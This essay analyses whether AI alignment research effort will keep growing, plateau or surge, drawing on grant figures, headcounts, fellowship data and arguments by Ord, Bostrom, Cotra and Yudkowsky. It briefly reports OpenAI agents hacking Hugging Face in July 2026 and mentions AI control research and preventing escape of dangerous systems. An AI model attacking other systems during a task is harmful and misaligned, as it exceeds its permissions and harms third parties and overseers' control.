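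BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, all but 27 of them in 2026. The average grant, about $7,200, is too small to pay for a career change, so the number of grants is a poor measure of the number of new researchers. BlueDot also makes career transition grants, which generally start at $20,000. It took over Coefficient Giving's programme for career changers in September, and its staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months. Halcyon Futures reports having supported 200 career transitions since it began.

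Adding up these programmes would count some people several times. Someone might take a BlueDot course, learn the machine-learning engineering that safety research requires at ARENA, and then become a MATS fellow before joining Anthropic. The research organisations also train people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans for a fellowship with more than 20 places a year.

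Together, the programmes at their present size can probably sustain growth of about 21% for the next two or three years. After that they would have to grow along with the field, as the exponential view assumes they will. Growth of 40% would require them to expand much sooner. MATS plans to grow tenfold anyway, having already gone from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories.

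The field has plenty of applicants. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold. The number of researchers who end up working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold, which is close to the rates McAleese's counts imply. Kidd says the post has less evidence behind it than he would like, and another version of it gives 1.5-fold for mentors. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, and MATS put another 63 on a waiting list. With more mentors and money, it could presumably have accepted 50% more people.

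Kidd thinks that training programmes and founders are the main constraint and that the field should aim to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. That would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. The main question for people who expect growth to flatten is whether the constraint can be lifted that quickly.

More recruits may not mean more alignment research, however. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that the typical MATS fellow had got worse over several cohorts, and that half of fellows could not really explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. Another thought that MATS had dropped the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment. Kidd replied that ratings from mentors and scores on coding tests had risen, and that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents.

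*MATS fellow selection* doesn't strongly support either side. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, and the coding test did not predict them. The stable ratings are some evidence against a steep decline, but they don't resolve the second critic's complaint, because mentors rate fellows on projects the mentors chose. If the critics are right, the number of FTEs could keep growing at 21% while alignment research in the narrow sense grew more slowly.

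### Whether growth was already slowing in 2025

McAleese chose an exponential curve for technical research because it fitted the data best. He found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. One reader thought the last points on the technical graphs were levelling off into an S-curve, and McAleese replied that the 2025 data were incomplete.

His reply explains only part of the flattening. His list has 10 technical organisations founded in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in roughly the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, 2025 would have ended with about seven, half as many as the year before. New organisations are also hard to find while they are small and have published little, so he probably missed some that already existed in September.

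The counting method is a bigger problem for the S-curve reading. Because McAleese applied 2025 headcounts to all earlier years, the graph rises only when a new organisation starts, not when an existing one hires. The five organisations founded in 2025 have a total of 24 people, so by this method the field grew by at most about 4% between 2024 and 2025. Real growth was almost certainly faster, since organisations such as Goodfire and Transluce, both founded in 2024, must have hired many of their people after their first year. The last points on the graph would look flat even if the field were growing as fast as ever, so they are equally poor evidence for an S-curve and for continued growth.

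Later data mostly point to continued growth. Before NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences had already accepted about a third more safety papers in 2026 than in all of 2025. FAR.AI, which had 15 researchers by both McAleese's count and its own, said in January 2026 that it would grow to more than 30 within a year. MATS had its largest cohort in summer 2026 and then added a third cohort to its year.

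None of this is a headcount, though, and organisations are more likely to announce expansion than contraction. Repeating the 2025 count with the same rules would show whether the field is still growing at 21%. If it is, a count in September 2026 should have found about 730 technical FTEs, and one in September 2027 should find about 880. A total still close to 620 in 2027 would mean that the reader who saw an S-curve was right.

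## The view that growth will flatten

Growth flattens once the number of people joining the field each year stops rising, because a bigger field loses more people each year. The field levels off when departures match arrivals, at a size equal to the yearly intake divided by the share who leave. If 190 people join the technical field each year, roughly the number 21% growth required in 2025–26, and 10% leave, it eventually levels off at 1,900. It would have about 1,130 people in September 2030, compared with 1,560 under exponential growth, and about 1,570 in 2038, compared with 7,150.

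In the early years, flattening growth would look almost the same as continued growth. If growth were flattening, a recount in September 2027 would find about 850 people instead of 880, a smaller difference than the errors in McAleese's counts. A recount could show that growth had stopped, but not that it was starting to flatten.

Hardly anyone seems to have published a forecast that gives a year and a level at which alignment research effort will plateau. Ord's 2014 essay comes closest, but it is about movements in general. One reader saw an S-curve in McAleese's data, but was describing the graph rather than making a forecast. More often, people assume flat effort as a cautious baseline because they don't want to rely on researchers who may never join the field. Even that can be too optimistic, since parts of the field have shrunk.

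The case for a plateau therefore depends on what limits recruitment. A limit produces a plateau only if it caps the number of people who join each year. If it only slows the growth of that number, the field keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate.

### People who have not joined yet

Ord argued that the people most easily persuaded join first, so each later recruit takes more effort. There is little sign of this among junior researchers. Applications to MATS were still growing 1.8-fold a year when Kidd reported on them. According to an estimate from the spring, research fellowships in AI safety will probably train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Some people attend more than one, but the technical field needs only a few hundred recruits a year to grow at 21%.

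The supply of senior people is harder to judge because few have been asked. *Industrializing a small field* compares AI safety with American research in the Second World War, when the science administrator Vannevar Bush personally recruited a handful of academics to mobilise the rest of the country's physicists. The essay finds little recruitment of that kind in AI safety. This suggests the pool isn't exhausted, though senior people might still decline if asked.

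### Mentors, managers and founders

The best-supported limit on growth is the shortage of people who can supervise others. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can already work without supervision, and rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for new posts.

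The study summarises impressions from interviews and contains no counts. But its finding is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for MATS, which mainly trains junior researchers.

Whether this causes a plateau depends on how many juniors become mentors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people in a field of 600 can each bring on one newcomer a year. If the number of mentors never rises, the field adds 100 people a year, and its growth rate falls from 17% to about 6% in ten years, before subtracting anyone who leaves. If mentors remain a sixth of the field, it keeps growing at 17%. In a fast-growing field, the number of mentors probably lags, because newcomers need years of experience before they can supervise anyone.

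Founders may be scarce too. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, argues that the field has plenty of fellowships and courses but far fewer ways to start an organisation that could employ the people they train. It thinks cheap early funding would persuade more people to try. Funders are short of people too. An estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more.

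Automation could lower the intake further. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because senior engineers get more out of AI tools and are better at spotting bad code. Headcount could then flatten while research output kept rising.

### Competition from AI companies

AI companies compete for many of the same people, which is one reason Coefficient Giving's larger grants allow for higher salaries. If the cost of a researcher doubles, doubling the funding adds no researchers.

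The effect on headcount depends on what the companies hire people to do. A researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic's safety team still belongs to the field, but one who leaves to make models more capable does not. There seems to be no published figure for how many take each route. Companies also bring in safety staff from outside the field. According to MATS Research, companies hire largely from their own engineering staff for jobs building safety measures into products, because the work requires years of industry experience. Competition for staff is therefore better evidence that research will get more expensive than that the field will stop growing.

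### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of the 2026 total in Manifund's bulletin, down from 72% in 2025. The fall comes entirely from the uncertain figures for other donors. In the cautious version of the table, which totals about $1.35 billion, Coefficient's share is 74%. That excludes Moskovitz's gifts through other funds. Acknowledgements in safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences are similarly concentrated, with 120 crediting Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's old name) and 10 crediting the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

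If Coefficient's giving returned to its 2025 level, the cautious total would still be about $760 million, more than the $566 million of 2025. If Coefficient stopped giving, about $350 million would remain, and many organisations would have to cut staff. Dependence on one donor is therefore more a reason to expect an occasional sharp fall than a gradual levelling off.

Coefficient aims to keep increasing its AI giving while it finds projects worth backing, and it has not said that its 2026 increase is temporary. But in the same year it raised its commitment to the recommendations of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion, and called that increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". A large increase in one year's commitments may therefore be a poor predictor of commitments the next year.

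New donors could reduce the dependence. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. Much of that wealth is presumably shares in AI companies, so a fall in their value would make many of the new donors poorer at the same time.

### Past reversals

The field has already lost a large donor suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 and hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

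Three organisations on McAleese's technical list, with 25 people in total, closed in 2024 or ended their technical work. The Future of Humanity Institute shut in April, after Oxford's philosophy faculty had blocked it from hiring and raising money since 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, ended its technical programme and turned to campaigning for a halt to AI development. The third was a research group at New York University whose leader, Sam Bowman, now works at Anthropic. Only the Future of Humanity Institute's closure looks like an outright loss to the field, and money wasn't the main cause of it.

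AI companies have also broken up safety teams. Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. These decisions are a poor guide to changes in headcount because companies often move staff to other teams. McAleese's estimate for OpenAI fell from 20 in one version of his 2022 table to 15 in 2025, but that difference is well within the error of both counts.

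The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 for reasons other than a lack of money. Its outgoing lead writes in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Many of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Other funders had meanwhile set up large programmes of their own.

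About $2.8 million of the fund's remaining $3.7 million will go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million is a seed grant to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds runs. The new fund has a full-time head and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. The old fund gave just under $35 million over nine years, a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone.

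The closure matters more for newcomers, since many people and organisations got their first grant from the fund. The successor accepts applications from anyone, but as of 1 November there was no public record of any grants from it. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) treats it as a new fund, not covered by the evaluation of the old one. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Manifund reports that the Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship and that the $10 million fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, appears to be winding down.

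### Which research areas have grown

Another version of the plateau view is that the field as a whole will keep growing but the part working on the hardest alignment questions will not. McAleese assigned one research area to each organisation on his 2025 list. The rows for active organisations add up to 624 people, compared with his stated total of 620.

| Research area | Active FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
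| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical safety research | 4 | 1% |
| Six smaller areas | 16 | 3% |

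Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and to keep them as it becomes more capable. The eight people work at three small organisations: Dovetail Research (5), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). MIRI had 10 before its programme ended, so by McAleese's method the area shrank from 17 people in 2022 to 8 in 2025. Its share of conference papers is similar, at 27 of 2,328 safety papers.

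These figures show that few organisations are dedicated to the subject and that most of the field's new jobs have been elsewhere. They don't measure how many people work on it, because a single label can hide an organisation's work on other subjects, and a third of the field is in a miscellaneous category that includes Google DeepMind. The 2025 list also leaves out nearly all independent researchers, who may be especially common in theoretical work. Paper counts can be misleading too. Only nine papers are about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, although Redwood Research, which pioneered this work, has just received more than $70 million.

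Hiring practices probably also slow growth. MATS Research found that organisations mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine work.

If solving alignment depended on agent foundations alone, the relevant effort would grow much more slowly than AI safety as a whole. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety, with a midpoint of about 10,000. The range combines several estimates that AI models made, mostly from McAleese's data. Twelve years of 21% growth would add 25,000 person-years to the midpoint, or 1.8 doublings. McAleese's table implies about 270 researcher-years on agent foundations so far, nearly all at MIRI. Eight people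 working for twelve years would add about 100, or less than half a doubling. If each doubling adds the same probability of success, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, agent foundations would gain about a quarter as much as AI safety as a whole.

This depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *How hard a problem is alignment?* says that comparing it with the hardest open problems in mathematics means believing both that much current work won't help with superintelligent AI and that success requires some abstract advance which at most a few people are working on. It says both claims are doubtful. Most safety work in other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, consists of adding precautions and fixing faults until the result is safe enough. The essay doesn't rule out that alignment needs a new field of knowledge first, as steam engine safety needed thermodynamics.

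*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, also predicts that the answer will come from experiments, because nearly all progress in deep learning has. That is a reasonable guess about today's systems, but people who worry about the lack of theorists think experiments on these systems may be misleading about much more capable ones.

Funders are beginning to put money into theory. Besides its $160 million grant to Resolution, Coefficient recently gave $10 million to help Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. On a smaller scale, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. If these grants lead to hiring, the theoretical part of the field could grow several-fold from its tiny base.

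### Growth after the losses

The best argument against the plateau view is that the field kept growing despite these reversals. In the two years after FTX collapsed, people founded 25 of the technical organisations on McAleese's list, and the yearly number of safety papers at the main conferences rose more than sevenfold. Organisations founded since 2023 have roughly 240 people, compared with 25 at the organisations that closed.

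The record is weaker evidence about the future of funding, because in 2022 the field could still rely on Open Philanthropy. Today no other donor is large enough to replace Coefficient.

Funders also don't report running out of projects to fund. Coefficient said in September 2026 that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". This counters the worry that good ideas will run out, but it supports the view that a shortage of people limits growth. If the number of mentors and founders rises slowly, the field could add roughly the same number of researchers each year even as its budget multiplies. The clearest early sign that this limit is easing would be an increase in the number of people able to supervise others, which no existing count measures.

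## The view that effort will surge when transformative AI looks near

People who expect a late surge think the limits on recruitment and funding will loosen once transformative AI looks close. One argument is that late work is worth more, so sensible people will save much of their effort for the end. Another is that warning signs will bring in people who ignored the problem earlier. People may not follow the first argument's advice about when to work. The second argument is a prediction that can be partly tested against events since 2023.

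### Why late work may be worth more

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord imagined someone who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. This nearsightedness makes early work worth less, because if she had waited, she would have known more and had better tools.

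Ord weighed this against reasons to work early. One is course setting, which means working out what the field should be doing. A field heading the wrong way benefits more the sooner it changes direction, and his example was a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs people with general skills. Self-improvement brings benefits for longer if it comes early, as when someone takes a degree at the start of a career or an organisation reduces its risk of collapse. Growth can bring the largest gains, since he thought an hour of early recruitment could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

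His last reason was serial depth, the number of steps that have to be done one after another. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and alignment may need discoveries that build on each other in the same way. Ord didn't know how many years ahead such work has to start. The examples he had seen in the business literature covered a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the early decades mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought a tenfold loss was plausible for early research on specific risks, and a tenfold gain was possible for early work on growth or direction. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing, or keeps donors and recruits interested.

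If late work were worth ten times as much as early work, a late surge would matter far more than the formula for the completion probability implies. Suppose 600 people work for ten years and then 3,000 people work for two, so that each period has 6,000 researcher-years. At a crowding exponent of 0.5, the last two years supply about 31% of the total output. Adding the tenfold difference in value raises their share to about 82%.

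Ord was writing when most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so the expected date has hardly moved, but twelve years have passed. Researchers can now run experiments on capable systems, and much of the nearsightedness should be gone. Applied today, his argument favours doing a large share of the specific research now and gives little reason to save effort for the 2030s.

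The argument also assumes that the early years go into building capacity. When an editor reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 and asked whether the community had used the decade well, one reader replied that it still lacked the talent and influence needed for big problems, and that people and money had moved away from good sources of growth several times. If so, the field is entering its late period with less capacity than Ord's plan called for.

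### A burst of progress once AGI exists

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a different reason for expecting late work to be worth more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He assumes they would live about 40 more years without it and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would then keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

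He then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long it is worth waiting. The answer depends heavily on how fast the research lowers the risk. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year.

In his more realistic model the speed changes as the technology develops:

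| Period | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate |
| Immediately after AGI becomes available | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| After that | Several years | About the same as before AGI |
| From then on | Indefinite | Very slow |

Before AGI, researchers must work without the systems that will matter most. Once they have one, they can run it in confinement, look for the ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the result a "safety windfall". In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. In some, speeding up development to reach the windfall sooner is even worth it.

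Bostrom gives plausible reasons for assuming this burst of progress, but the main text has no measurements of how much safety research sped up when researchers first got access to a new kind of system. His conclusions also apply only to the interests of people alive today. He had planned to ask which timing would minimise existential risk too, but set that question aside and says he may never return to it.

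In Bostrom's model, safety progress depends only on the date, not on the number of researchers. He therefore gives a reason to think that a researcher-year after AGI is worth more than one before it, but no reason to expect more researchers. If only a few hundred alignment researchers were ready when the pause began, they would presumably make less progress during it than several thousand would.

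The plan also needs somebody to pause. Bostrom thinks company leaders or policymakers may have more control over the length of a pause than over the date when AGI becomes possible. He lists more than a dozen ways that pausing, or campaigning for a pause, could backfire, several of which would directly affect research effort. If people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may carry less weight. AI companies might also unite against the campaign and give safety researchers fewer resources. But a failed campaign could increase funding for safety work, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

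### Cotra's "crunch time"

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. In October 2025 she talked to 80,000 Hours about "crunch time", the period after AI systems have automated most of AI research at the leading companies. She thinks 10 to 30 years of ordinary AI progress might then happen in a year or two, or even in six months. She proposes moving as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to alignment, defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, and tools that help people reason and reach agreements. According to Cotra, the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this plan.

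AI systems would do most of the work, but people would have to notice that the period had begun and decide to redirect the labour. Cotra says the plan needs a window of at least six months to a year in which AI is very useful but still controllable. It fails if AI goes from moderately capable to superintelligent in days or weeks, or if the systems are good only at making AI more efficient.

Cotra thinks the most likely cause of failure is that companies won't redirect much labour. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety, or 0.1%. That could still be more safety labour than it had before, but it would be small compared with how fast everything else was moving. Companies have not said what share they would redirect, and they would then be under great pressure from competitors. Large companies also find it hard to change direction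 suddenly, so Cotra would like them to raise the share that goes to safety gradually as the systems improve.

Donors may be slow too. Wiblin, the interviewer, said that in a donor's place he might hesitate for a long time, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. Cotra agreed, and said that at Open Philanthropy a fairly junior employee usually found a grant opportunity and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, through two to four layers. Nobody would want to spend a billion dollars on one kind of automated research that way.

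Even a decisive donor might be unable to buy access to the best AI systems. A company with a large lead could keep them to itself, or the price of computing power could rise beyond what a foundation can afford. Cotra suggests that foundations hold shares in companies such as Nvidia, which should gain value as computing power becomes more expensive. She expects the best models to be for sale at least at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies are close competitors.

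Cotra still said funders "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time" to act, and she would prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years rather than one.

### Whether there will be an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered people who thought AGI was too far off to work on yet by arguing that no clear signal to start will ever come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but when two actors in the room pretended not to care, only 10% did. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

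The usual explanation is that people look at each other to see whether there is an emergency, while each tries to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thinks AI progress will only ever produce ambiguous evidence that transformative AI is near, because experts will always be able to explain a particular advance away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier than they had thought. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

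Yudkowsky thought forecasts of AGI had very little basis. In one survey, AI researchers put a 50% chance of machines being able to do all occupations 121 years away, while those asked a slightly different question, about all tasks, put it 44 years away. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He expected this kind of uncertainty to last until very near the end. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his closing warning that people who wait for a signal would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

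He claimed that no event would create common knowledge that the time to act had come. He allowed that funding and enthusiasm might rise, and that respectable people might start to say AGI was 10 or 15 years away. A rise in spending therefore doesn't refute him, nor does a worried company hiring more safety staff.

One of his predictions already looks right. He listed three signs that leading scientists had said would convince them AGI was near, and one was AI that seems smart in conversation. Chatbots arguably reached that point in late 2022, yet informed forecasters' dates still differ by 15 years, partly because they define the event differently.

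Some readers thought people could build an alarm. One pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools hold fire drills, so researchers could train themselves to respond to a milestone chosen in advance. Another suggested asking researchers what their personal alarm would be.

Cotra wants AI companies to publish regular reports of their best internal test scores, the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, and their most worrying safety incidents. She doubts that test scores alone would alarm anyone, because AI systems keep reaching the top of each test and researchers then write a harder one. Faster research inside the companies would be clear evidence but would come very late. She also thinks raising the alarm would take a public argument, as with Covid, in which well-known sceptics look at the data and change their minds.

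### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, about seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI made the most specific promise of a large increase in alignment effort. It created a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

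Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The company broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. As the company bought more chips, the team's share of the total would shrink. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold in four years, that share would fall from 20% to 2%.

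This is a single case, and it is hard to tell how much commercial pressure contributed, because Sutskever had also taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But it is the best available evidence on whether a company will keep a numerical promise to redirect resources. OpenAI broke its promise within a year, when giving up the chips would have set the company back far less than it would during crunch time.

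### How donors have responded

Donors have reacted much more strongly. Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for steeply increasing its AI grants in 2026. First, many experts, including the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI that writes software, revenue growth at AI companies and personal daily use of AI. Second, new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money well.

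Coefficient has also removed some of the obstacles Cotra described. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved its first $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

The best evidence for a late surge is that the largest donor acted on signs of approaching AI, although none of those signs was an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense and many experts still interpret them differently. A few people who control a lot of money can respond without waiting for society to agree. A surge of scientists from other fields would require thousands of people to decide individually, and many of them would be watching what their colleagues do.

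Coefficient's second reason supports an earlier and smoother rise in effort. If organisations need time to expand, a donor who expects a large increase in funding in two years should start building capacity now, and Coefficient says it is doing so.

Other donors have started or expanded programmes, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons began in July 2026 and now aims to run funding rounds monthly instead of quarterly. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and the training-data company Mercor announced $5 million for safety research. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33.

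Some of the money is moving slowly. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety research between May and August 2026 and was due to decide on two of them over the summer. By 1 November it had not named any recipients. The OpenAI Foundation had named three people working on AI resilience, its programme for AI safety and related risks, and described the team in August as "still small". It offered researchers no way to apply for AI safety grants, and it had still not listed the grants it had been finalising since June.

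The OpenAI Foundation also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety at Schmidt Sciences, and Schmidt's website lists no successor. When experienced grantmakers are this scarce, a new donor may grow partly by taking staff from an old one. Coefficient said in September that it was hiring aggressively, but in mid-October its careers page had no open roles. It may have been between hiring rounds.

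### How companies and governments have responded

The clearest warning sign so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Such a pause can make a company's systems safer, but it doesn't increase the number of alignment researchers.

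Anthropic moved about 150 of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. That is nearly four times the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese counted at the company a year earlier, so a worried company can reassign many people quickly. But the new work is close to what product engineers already do. Security helps prevent the theft or escape of dangerous systems, but none of the three areas is alignment research. Moving 150 engineers into alignment would probably take much longer, because most would need training and supervision.

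In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. If the other two slowed AI development, they would increase cumulative research effort by delaying transformative AI, even if nobody new joined the field. At 21% annual growth, the technical field would have had about 730 people by September, so a year's delay would add roughly 730 researcher-years, or more if the field kept growing.

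The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that President Trump refused to slow AI down while AI executives were asking for caution. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Auditing may create jobs in evaluation and security, but the accord gives companies little reason to do more alignment research.

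This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. Even after an AI system had attacked another company, the head of a leading AI developer and the president of the United States disagreed in public about whether to slow down. But donors and companies acted despite the disagreement.

Growth in alignment staffing is much harder to estimate, because the last headcount predates most of the new grants and all of the events of summer 2026. Organizations have published plans to grow, but many of these plans are for training people or for work on other risks. For example, BlueDot plans to grow from 20 staff to about 50 in the next year, and the ten projects it would most like founders to start are all in biosecurity. Donors have clearly responded to signs that transformative AI is near, but it is unknown whether the number of people doing alignment research has risen any faster than it would have anyway.

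### Anthropic's public offering

The next test will be what people at AI companies do with their own money. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion.

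If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But the founders have not promised any particular share to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the value of all this giving depends on the share price. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations by up to three to one, so staff giving could be larger than you would expect from their salaries and shares.

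The dependence of alignment funding on Anthropic's share price may support the late-surge view. The shares should be worth most when investors think powerful AI is coming soon, which is also when alignment researchers would most need the money. Cotra's suggestion that foundations hold Nvidia shares works the same way. However, a serious accident or a strict new law might persuade everyone that alignment is urgent while cutting the value of the shares that were going to pay for it.

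Rich founders have often been slow to give. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in KSL's version of Pollard's story that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". He thinks AI donors may be quicker because they expect both extreme danger and extreme benefits from the technology. At least one of Anthropic's founders plans to make a donation within weeks.

Most of the employees' money will take longer, because many of them cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Ord gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. If it does, even donations made on the first possible day would leave alignment organisations less than two years to hire researchers and get results.

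## The view that AI systems will supply most of the late effort

Organisations need years to turn donations into working researchers. An AI system that could do alignment research would remove most of that delay, because anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies at once. If 100,000 copies each did the work of one full-time researcher, they would do 10,000 researcher-years of work in about five weeks. *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives roughly that figure for all the work people have done on AI safety so far.

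People who hold this view expect a forecast of human headcount to leave out most of the effort. They disagree about how much the earlier human work will matter and how far anyone could rely on the AI systems' results.

### The plans at AI companies and at Resolution

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher", a system that would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI lists help with solving alignment among its reasons for building one. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope for a safety breakthrough from AI systems that help design their successors. But OpenAI does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

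The case for automating alignment research doesn't require much optimism. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that AI models already contribute to the development of their successors, and examines whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. If they can't, alignment research will continue at human speed while capabilities research accelerates. Developers would then have to hold their systems back or hope that alignment turns out to be easy.

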